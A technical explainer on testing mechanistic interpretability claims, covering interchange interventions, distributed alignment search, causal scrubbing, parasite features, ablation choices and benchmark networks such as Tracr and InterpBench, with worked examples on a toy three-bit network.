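SEQUENTIAL agrees with the network only when the base and the source have the same x3. It fails, for example, on base 1 1 0 and source 1 0 1. Both inputs sum to 2 and produce hidden activations (2, 1, 0), so the swap leaves the activations unchanged and the network still returns 0. In SEQUENTIAL, the swap changes t from 0 to 1 while x3 stays at 0, so the output becomes 1.

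A better alignment map at the hidden layer can't fix this, because any map gives the same result for identical activations. After any swap at this layer, the network's output depends only on the two sums, but SEQUENTIAL often gives different answers for pairs with the same two sums. Choosing the more common answer for each of the 16 combinations of sums gets at most 40 of the 64 pairs right. So no map at this layer, however complicated, can give SEQUENTIAL an IIA above 62.5%.

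TABLE passes even though the best reading of its row number from the hidden layer is right on only half of the inputs. It passes because swapping the whole layer makes the network produce the source's output, and giving TABLE the source's row number makes it return that output too. Any program that matches the network and computes its output from a single variable will score 100% on this test, so COUNT's 100% is no better evidence than TABLE's. The reason to prefer COUNT is still that we can read c from the hidden layer without error.

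A good program can also fail if the alignment is wrong. Although c equals h1 on every input, aligning c with h1 alone gives COUNT an IIA of 50%. For example, if the base is 0 0 0 and the source is 0 1 1, swapping only h1 gives hidden activations of (2, 0, 0) and an output of 2, where COUNT gives 0. The network uses the sum through all three units, so changing only one of them produces a combination that never occurs without intervention.

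### Learning the alignment map

A low IIA may therefore mean that the program is wrong or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the logical AND of two bits:

h1 = 0.94\*x1 - 0.34\*x2

h2 = 0.34\*x1 + 0.94\*x2

output = true if h1 + h2 > 1.8

The program being tested has one variable for each input bit and returns "true" if both are 1. With the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1), replacing the program's first variable with its source value makes the program return "true". If we align this variable with h1, the same swap in the network combines the source's h1 of 0.60 with the base's h2 of 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network returns "false" and the program fails the test. But the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so if we rotate the hidden activations back, the two new coordinates equal x1 and x2.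 Swapping the first of these and rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the network returns "true" and the same program passes in the new coordinates.

Earlier studies had to search through groups of units for an alignment, and would have missed this one because neither unit stands for one bit. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation instead. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. For each training pair, the method rotates the activations of the base and the source, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. It then measures how much probability the network gives to the program's answer y, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce

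loss = - (sum over training pairs of log p(y))

The network's weights stay fixed during training, and the researcher then measures the IIA on other pairs. Because the program's answers guide the search, DAS looks for the alignment most favourable to the program. A low IIA after a thorough search is therefore stronger evidence against a program than a high IIA is for it.

Geiger and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of 100% on two tasks. In the first, a small network received four items w, x, y and z and had to decide whether the statements "w = x" and "y = z" were both true or both false. The program for this task computes the two equalities and compares them. In the second, a language model read two sentences that differed in one word and had to decide whether the first entailed the second. The program for this task has a variable for whether one of the differing words entails the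 other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

Further analysis showed a difference between the two tasks that their perfect IIA scores did not reveal. In the equality task, the researchers could not split the representation of "w = x" into separate representations of w and x, so the network had apparently computed the relation. In the entailment task, the apparent representation of entailment consisted of two representations of word identity. Swapping it passed on the identities of both words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The program was correct that this information determines the answer, but wrong about where the network computes entailment.

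### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. In an interchange intervention, researchers usually change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they make only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis matches a part of the network to a variable in the program, they replace that part's activations with those from a randomly chosen input on which the variable has the same value. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they take its activations from any random input. They work backwards from the output, then compare the network's average performance with and without these replacements.

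Scrubbing detects programs that leave out something important. Suppose someone claims that the three-bit network's hidden layer carries only x1. Scrubbing then replaces the activations for 1 0 0 with those for a random input that begins with 1, and the output is wrong half the time.

But causal scrubbing cannot reject every false hypothesis, and all three of our programs pass it perfectly. For COUNT, all inputs with the same c have the same hidden activations, so scrubbing changes nothing. For TABLE, each row number belongs to a single input, so scrubbing can only replace an input's activations with themselves. For SEQUENTIAL, suppose the hypothesis is that the hidden layer carries t and x3 together. The inputs 0 0 0 and 1 1 0 agree on both values, so scrubbing may replace the activations (2, 1, 0) with (0, 0, 0), but the output is 0 either way. The output is also unchanged for the other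 three pairs of inputs that share both values. Causal scrubbing only checks whether inputs that the program groups together are interchangeable. A program with very small groups is therefore almost certain to pass, and so is one in which the inputs in each group happen to share an output.

An interchange test would also accept SEQUENTIAL if we swapped t and x3 together. The earlier test rejected the program because we swapped t without x3, which is possible only if the network represents them separately.

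An average score can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 inputs, and scrubbing turns five correct answers into errors and five errors into correct answers. The average is still 90%, although ten outputs have changed. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal these changes.

### When the map does the computing

At the input layer, inputs with the same sum are still distinct, and a suitable map lets SEQUENTIAL pass. The map replaces (x1, x2) with (x1 xor x2, x2) and leaves x3 unchanged. It is reversible because x1 is the xor of the two new coordinates. The first new coordinate equals t on every input, so we align t with it.

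The pair that failed before now passes. The map sends the base 1 1 0 to (0, 1, 0) and the source 1 0 1 to (1, 0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1, 0), and reversing the map turns this into the input 0 1 0. The network returns 1 on that input, which is SEQUENTIAL's answer. The network's answer matches SEQUENTIAL's for all 64 pairs, so the IIA is 100%.

At this point the network has not computed anything, including t. The map computed the xor, and the intervention then ran the network on another of its eight ordinary inputs. The result depends only on the network's outputs, so any other network that computes parity would get the same score, whatever its internal steps.

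The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, by which an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm, shows that this problem is general. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
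- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two stages. The first covers activations that occur on ordinary inputs, and gives each input a different number in every coordinate. There are enough real numbers to do this whenever the inputs are countable. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the value of every variable. The second stage covers swaps, which combine coordinates from different inputs into a set that no single input produces. Because the first stage leaves these sets unassigned, the map can send them anywhere. It sends them to unused activations from which the network outputs the algorithm's answer, so in effect the map contains a list of all the correct results.

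So with unrestricted maps, a perfect IIA score shows only that the program matches the network's behaviour perfectly. The theorem does not cover the three-bit network's hidden layer, but only because that layer violates the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely satisfy that assumption before training, if one ignores rounding.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on a three-layer network that performed the four-item equality task with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA for a program that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network stops keeping the two results separate there. With a reversible neural network as the map, the IIA was nearly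 perfect in every layer and gave no sign of such a change. A powerful map also gave an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

They also used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their program has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it chooses the name accordingly. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the program perfectly with untrained models of every size. After full training, the small models that failed to learn the task aligned less well than their untrained versions, but still to a considerable degree.

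An untrained model cannot produce the right name by itself, but it will do so if the map gives it suitable activations. The map learns those activations in training. If the source and the base are the same sentence, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. IIA measured mostly on pairs of different sentences will barely reflect this failure, so behavioural match needs to be reported separately.

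Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. Simpler non-linear maps reached that level later. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This suggests that linear maps depend more on what the model has learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

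Even powerful maps failed for one equality-task program, which copies the first item into a variable and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the activations seemed to contain the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their map. If that is right, a low IIA from a non-linear map may reflect the map's design rather than the network's.

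The choice between linear and non-linear maps is called the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps miss whatever a network stores non-linearly, but once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

### Parasite features

The problem remains even when the map is linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like one variable. The first direction only separates the inputs into two groups, and the second only pushes the output one way or the other.

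Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that takes the value -1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. An absurd program chooses a singular verb for "the man" and a plural verb for "the woman", which is plainly not how the model works.

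A numerical example shows how the program can pass. Let g be the value of the new neuron and n the position along the direction that controls the verb, and suppose the verb is plural when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is -0.5 for each, while g is -1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". We rotate these axes by 45 degrees, which gives new coordinates proportional to g + n and g - n, and align the program's variable with the first. Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" has to raise g + n by 2 and leave g - n unchanged, so it adds 1 to both g and n. The new n is 0.5, and the model chooses a plural verb. The two inputs differed only in g, but the rotation caused the swap to add half of that difference to n, which the model does use.

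Sutter and colleagues define a discriminative direction for a feature as one along which every input with the feature lies above some threshold δ and every input without it lies below -δ. They define a steering direction as one along which activations above a threshold always lead to one output behaviour and activations below the negative of that threshold always lead to another. A feature found by an alignment map is a parasite feature if the map combines a discriminative and a steering direction that operate independently in the model.

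A general linear map can make this combination more easily than a rotation can. With one coordinate swapped, the intervention has the form

new activations = base + [r · (source - base)] \* w

The map reads the difference between source and base along direction r and writes it along direction w. In a rotation, r and w are the same, so at most half of the difference can reach a steering direction perpendicular to the discriminative one. If the extra neuron's values were -0.1 and 0.1, a rotation could raise n by at most 0.1, which would not change the verb. Other linear maps can use different directions for r and w and multiply the difference by any amount.

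They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever

gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 \* δ)

The threshold is the steering threshold. The gap is the smallest distance between any input's position along the steering direction and the steering thresholds, and the reach is the largest distance of any input from zero along that direction. The spread is how much inputs in the same group differ along the discriminative direction. Suppose feminine subjects lie between 1 and 1.5 along the discriminative direction, masculine subjects lie between -1.5 and -1, and all of them lie at -0.5 along the steering direction, whose threshold is 0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35, so the condition holds. A map that passes on half of each difference will move "the man" from -0.5 to at least 0.5 when the source is feminine, which makes the verb plural.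 When the source is masculine, it will move "the man" to -0.25 at most, and the verb will stay singular.

This condition doesn't require any connection between the two directions, and the researchers expect it to hold often in real models. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which a rotation is enough.

### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

To see whether real models have such directions, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the absurd agreement program. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates, one of which the intervention swaps. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, swapping that coordinate made the subject's gender control the verb's number. They scored each map by how much the swap raised the log-odds of the verb that the program predicts. In another language model, Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.83, which multiplies the odds by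 about 17, compared with 2.03, or about 8 times, for the best rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, with best scores of 2.46 and 2.53, so restricting the map to rotations gave no protection against the absurd program there. For comparison, a map for genuine number agreement in Pythia scored 4.3, which multiplies the odds by about 74.

Researchers had considered the second program plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose the agreement program. To add 27 and 64, it adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and a carry variable records whether the ones add up to more than 9. If we replace the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets more than 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers could not align the carry with the model using rotations,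 but Sutter and colleagues did so using the slightly more flexible map.

Several further tests suggest that they had not found the carry the model uses. They trained the same kind of map for false programs in which the carry changes the answer by a whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All of these programs reached at least 96.6% accuracy under intervention, even though no sensible method of addition changes the answer by, for example, 7 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. The high score for 10 is therefore no evidence that the model uses the carry this way, although it doesn't prove the opposite.

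They then placed test inputs at different points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but moving along that diagonal didn't change the output. The output changed along the other diagonal. All the original sums lay between the region where the answer rises by 10 and the region where it falls by 10. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions for singular and plural verbs.

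Finally, they removed the two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average (varying by 0.13 points). If the model had depended on these dimensions for its carry, accuracy should have fallen far more. Sutter and colleagues note that later parts of a language model can make up for a missing component, so a small loss isn't conclusive. The model may also represent the carry non-linearly somewhere else.

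The weakest part of the argument is the definition's requirement that the two directions operate independently. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to define in a deep network, and they use an informal idea of it. They suggest that the requirement should usually be met if the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb, or if moving along one does not affect how the other steers the output. The first condition is convincing for the agreement program. It helps less with addition, because a carry and a change of ten are related in any correct sum, so the argument there depends mainly on the tests inside the model.

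### The dispute over subspace illusions

Parasite features are a new version of an older concern. Sutter and colleagues recount that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described an "interpretability illusion" that also involves two directions. The first separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, because it lies in the null space of the later layers, the directions those layers ignore. The second is dormant, which means that it doesn't vary with the feature on ordinary inputs but changes the output if an intervention activates it. An intervention along a line between the two uses the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues regarded the result as unfaithful because it exploits the null space.

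Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly in the null space. Suppose a network stores a feature equally in two coordinates, and the next layer reads only the second. Swapping values along the diagonal between the two coordinates changes the first, which the next layer ignores, but it also transfers the feature's real value. On this view, an explanation isn't false just because it uses the null space. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, is an author of both the original paper and the reply.

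The reply is right about the null space. The two cases differ in whether the coordinate that affects the output also varies with the feature on ordinary inputs. In the example with two equal coordinates, swapping only the second already changes the output as predicted. In the example with the extra neuron, swapping only n does nothing because "the man" and "the woman" have the same n. Swapping only g also does nothing, because g has no outgoing connections. The effect appears only when the map combines n and g. In a large network, the directions may be harder to separate because several of them can carry the same feature.

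Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusion as a special case of a parasite feature, which combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction. The discriminative direction may have a real use in another task, and the model may regularly use the steering direction. A check for activity in the null space, or for activations that never occur naturally, can therefore miss a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues consider the combination unfaithful because the two directions are unrelated, regardless of where they lie.

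### How far the safeguards help

Limiting the complexity of the map prevents it from storing a complete list of answers, but even rotations can find parasites. Restricting the map to rotations also doesn't stop SEQUENTIAL from passing at the input layer. If we rotate x1 and x2 by 45 degrees, one coordinate is proportional to x1 + x2. Replacing the base's value of that coordinate with the source's gives the network the source's x1 + x2 and the base's x3, so its output always matches SEQUENTIAL's. For base 1 1 0 and source 1 0 1, the altered input is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which sums to 1 and gives an output of 1. This map is very simple, but the test intervenes before the network has computed anything. Researchers should therefore report where they aligned a variable as well as how complex the map was.

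Sutter and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be either. Proposed solutions included measuring how much a probe can memorise and showing how its accuracy rises with its complexity. The second can also be applied to alignment maps. If a linear map reaches a high IIA and a more complex one adds little, the network probably performs most of the computation itself, but if only an eight-layer map succeeds, the map may be performing it instead.

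Testing on new examples exposes maps that have memorised their training data, but only if the right things are new. In the mango task, the non-linear map's IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, yet the same kind of map had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new examples also fails to detect parasite features. In one experiment in *Parasite Features*, the map made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged the sentence positive or negative. Although all the nouns and adjectives in the test were new, the swap still raised the odds of the predicted judgement about 37-fold, because the directions for topic and sentiment also apply to new words.

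Untrained networks are a useful control for non-linear maps. If a program aligns just as well with random weights, its score on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned. The comparison is less useful for parasites, because training may create both of the directions that the map joins. An untrained model is unlikely to contain a direction that reliably controls whether a verb is singular or plural, so the program could align poorly with it even if the trained model's score is spurious.

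False programs are a better control in that case. The researcher keeps the same network, layer and kind of map, but changes the program to one the network cannot plausibly be using, such as one whose carry adds 7. If the false programs score as highly as the candidate, the score does not support the candidate. Each false program only requires training the map again, which took 95 minutes per layer on one graphics processor in the addition experiment.

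Independence checks address parasites most directly. They include removing the directions that the map found, plotting where ordinary inputs lie among the output regions, and swapping each direction separately. No single check is decisive, because networks have backup mechanisms and features can overlap. The checks also would not have exposed TABLE, whose variable we aligned with the whole hidden layer, because removing that layer destroys the output and ordinary inputs already lie where they should. The objection to TABLE is still that nobody can reliably read its row number from that layer.

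## Testing the measures on networks whose program is known

A faithfulness score of 0.85 means little until we know what correct and incorrect explanations score on the same measure. We can't learn this from an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows for certain which explanation of it is correct. Researchers have often used circuits worked out by hand as the standard, but those circuits may be incomplete or wrong. The alternative is to start with a program, build a network that runs it, and check whether that program scores higher than others on the measure.

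### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in a text. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a transformer's feedforward layers do. Select-aggregate operations, like attention, move information between positions by selecting some and averaging their values.

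One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the text "xacx", an elementwise operation marks the positions with 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first converts a program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately into an attention or feedforward block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it joins the blocks and writes out the weight matrices. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, the shared set of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. The network for the x-counting program has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the shares. Because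 the marks have their own dimension, a reader can check whether the network computes them by looking at a single number.

COUNT would compile in much the same way. Averaging the three bits gives c/3, and a feedforward block turns the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 into 0, 1, 0 and 1. For numerical inputs, Tracr approximates such functions with straight-line pieces. The three-bit network also gets parity from the sum this way.

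Compiled networks are much more orderly than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that its variables never overlap. In a trained network, features may share directions because there are more of them than dimensions, which is known as superposition. Tracr's networks also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling of activations that most transformers use. A method that only looked for non-zero weights could therefore do very well on compiled networks but be useless on trained ones.

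Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition. But compression leaves the rest of the structure unchanged, and any component that was all zeros remains so.

### Training a network to follow a program

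InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to follow given programs. Of these, 85 were each trained to follow a Tracr network. The last follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

Gupta and colleagues use interchange interventions to train the new network. They first assign each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. During training, they make the same swap in both networks and penalise any difference between the outputs. This does not stop parts with no assigned role from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the new network adds up three units with the values 3x + 2, x and -x. Only the first unit has an assigned role. If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 2, swapping the first unit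 gives 8 + 1 - 1 = 8, which matches the program's output for x = 2. Swapping the second unit should leave the output at 5, but it gives 5 + 2 - 1 = 6.

The researchers therefore add a strictness penalty:

loss = behaviour loss + swap loss + w \* strictness loss

The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers in ordinary runs, and the strictness loss penalises wrong answers after a swap in an unassigned part. The weight w ranges from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task. The 16 main models were trained until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Without the strictness penalty, many unassigned parts affected the output.

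The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. The InterpBench models also respond more like ordinary networks when researchers remove the parts that a circuit discovery method has rejected. These checks are encouraging but limited, as the models are very small and each runs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues also found that the models have unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores. This may put gradient-based discovery methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues hold that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models, but the small gradients are a reason to doubt this for gradient-based methods.

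The models also may not follow their programs exactly. Replacing an unassigned part's activations with their average had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did, possibly because the part adds the same constant on every input. The strictness penalty doesn't discourage such a constant because a swap preserves it, whereas zeros remove it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". Training also controls only what happens when a whole attention head or feedforward layer changes. TABLE's perfect IIA on the three-bit network showed that more than one program can pass such a test.

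### What to put in place of the missing parts

To score a circuit, researchers have to replace everything outside it with something. They may use zeros (zero ablation), averages over many inputs (mean ablation) or activations from another input (resampling). The choice can decide which of two circuits looks better, even in the three-bit network. Suppose we keep two of its three hidden units, ablate the third, and count any output above 0.5 as 1. The circuits then match the network at the following rates, with resampling averaged over all eight source inputs:

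| units kept | zero ablation | mean ablation | resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 82.8% |
| h1 and h3 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| h2 and h3 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 68.8% |

Zero ablation ranks the circuit with h1 and h3 above the one with h2 and h3, and the other two methods reverse the order. The average of h1 is 1.5, which is enough to make the output 1 when the sum is 1. Mean ablation keeps this constant contribution and zero ablation removes it. Both scores are correct. Zero ablation tests whether the network still works without the unit, while mean ablation tests whether it still works when the unit's value doesn't vary between inputs.

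Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar effects in published circuits. The researchers who discovered the name-completion circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits. Miller and colleagues changed one choice in the ablation method at a time. The score fell when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only where the circuit specified. It rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, and the version closest to the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%.

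The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average hid many poor matches.

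The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method even in a compiled network. Miller and colleagues examined Tracr's x-counting network, in which a connection from the input to an attention head carries each token's position. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same for every text, but zero ablation destroys it. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had included it in the "true" circuit and then tested three discovery methods that used or approximated resampling, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and applied all three methods to connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

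### Keeping components or connections

Discovery methods often select individual connections between components, but many researchers then score the circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component it includes. In one InterpBench model, this increases the number of connections from the 30 in the circuit's diagram to 587.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, and the researchers varied how common the words were. Scoring whole components instead of the selected connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

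The more lenient scoring also hid how the circuits were related. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, those specific to one group of words also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So although the circuits for rare and common words had different connections, the models may not copy these words by different mechanisms.

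A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure then found circuits that differed in structure and function. The language-model experiment could still have missed accuracy differences below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and it did not look for specialisation inside components.

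### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that depends on the method may still be useful for choosing between circuits if it usually puts the better one first. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, tests this on circuits of equal size, so that neither has an advantage from keeping more of the network. Its validation faithfulness F compares the output probabilities of a circuit S with those of the intact model on 100 prompts:

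F(S) = - (average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs)

The yardstick is held-out agreement Q, the share of answers on another 100 prompts for which the circuit and the model agree. To measure Q, the researchers always replace the excluded connections by resampling from three other prompts. A pair is misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that the faithfulness score prefers W, although B reproduces the model's answers more often. The pair of two-unit circuits in the three-bit network is an example if we use zero ablation for the score and resampling for the yardstick.

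The study covers four tasks with published circuits in language models and ten InterpBench tasks. The researchers first made candidates by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a known circuit with others from outside it. Even when F also used resampling, it misranked some pairs of edited circuits in all 14 tasks. In one task, Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year, and Q counts valid years instead of agreement with the model. On this task, F misranked 4.4% of pairs when it used resampling and 53.4% when it used zero ablation, which is about as bad as choosing at random. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

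Misranking also occurred among circuits from four automated discovery methods. ACDC removes connections when doing so hardly changes the output. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, EAP-IG averages those gradients over several points between two inputs, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The results below are for the four language-model tasks under resampling.

| discovery method | pairs misranked | average loss in Q when misranked |
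|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is calculated from 300 answers, so one different answer changes it by a third of a point. Some of these reversals may come from chance differences between the two sets of prompts. Others may arise because F compares probabilities and Q compares only the chosen answers. But two scores based on the margin between right and wrong answers misranked similar shares of these pairs, 16.4% and 17.6%.

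The researchers attribute much of the problem to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they compute something different from what they would in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it works well on these altered inputs, even if it reproduces the model's ordinary behaviour less well.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q values differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the intact model's signals on excluded connections, without changing the circuits. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, found those that corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, and checked them on the held-out prompts. Restoring signals corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring them on about 5% of the groups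 of excluded connections was enough.

So a circuit's ranking can depend on the signals around it. But with up to 50 attempts per pair, the search might also find restorations that overturn correct rankings, so the figure of 96 doesn't show that keeping signals intact generally ranks the better circuit higher. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so the researchers don't propose restoration as a new score.

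Q measures behavioural match, not mechanism, and because it depends on resampling, context distortion can affect it too. The rise on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling produce very different rankings of the circuits. It doesn't show that the resampling ranking reflects how well the circuits capture the mechanism. The known InterpBench circuits have a Q of at least 97%, which supports using Q there, but the published circuit for completing Python documentation has a Q of only 34%.

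### Random circuits and wrong programs

A useful control is a random circuit of the same size as the discovered one. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a system to remove connections from GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000. For the task of choosing "he" or "she", the system kept 628 connections. The resulting circuit scored 0.997, where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, while a random circuit of the same size scored 0.00. Removing the discovered circuit from the model eliminated the behaviour, and the circuit contained all seven components that earlier researchers had identified.

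The comparison with the random circuit shows that not just any 628 connections would do. But a random circuit may be easy to beat, because it can lack complete routes from the input to the output. Circuits with a few wrong parts are harder to reject. On name completion, the edited circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* had an average Q of 95% with 5% of their connections replaced and 66% with 20% replaced, compared with 99% for the original. In the three-bit network, the three possible two-unit circuits average 67% under zero ablation, so the 62.5% for h1 and h3 is below the average for a random choice.

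The corresponding control for a program is a wrong program. Testing false carry programs exposed a misleading alignment in Llama, and researchers who replace attention heads with programs can try a program written for a different kind of head. The wrong program should give the same outputs as the right one, because otherwise comparing behaviour would be enough to reject it. A network compiled from COUNT would be a good test case, with SEQUENTIAL and TABLE as the wrong programs.

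Researchers can also report several ablations side by side. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides software that reports six diagnostics and matched baselines, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. If a circuit does well under mean ablation but badly under zero ablation, for example, it probably depends on a constant signal from outside the circuit. Agreement between measures is reassuring but not conclusive. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, all three scoring formulas ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks.

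### Comparing two networks without writing down the program

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to state what it is. If a small model and a large one share one, researchers could study the small model and apply the result to both. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

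Their algorithm, Congruity, makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the second. Two networks are close if a linear map can turn the activations of each into those of the other with little error. The algorithm does the same starting from the second network, and repeats both comparisons many times. If p1 and p2 are the shares of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is closer, then

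congruity = 1 - |p1 + p2 - 1|

When the two networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so p1 and p2 are both about 0.5 and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3. One weakness of the formula is that opposite results cancel out, so p1 = 1 and p2 = 0 also give a congruity of 1. This could happen if the second network's variants were spread widely around a tight cluster of the first's.

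Sun and Toneva tested the algorithm on networks with known programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this task. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer for each program and used the InterpBench training method to make 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high for networks with the same program and low for those with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. This is a good wrong-program control because all six programs solve the same task, but it relies on the training method to keep the program the same in every variant.

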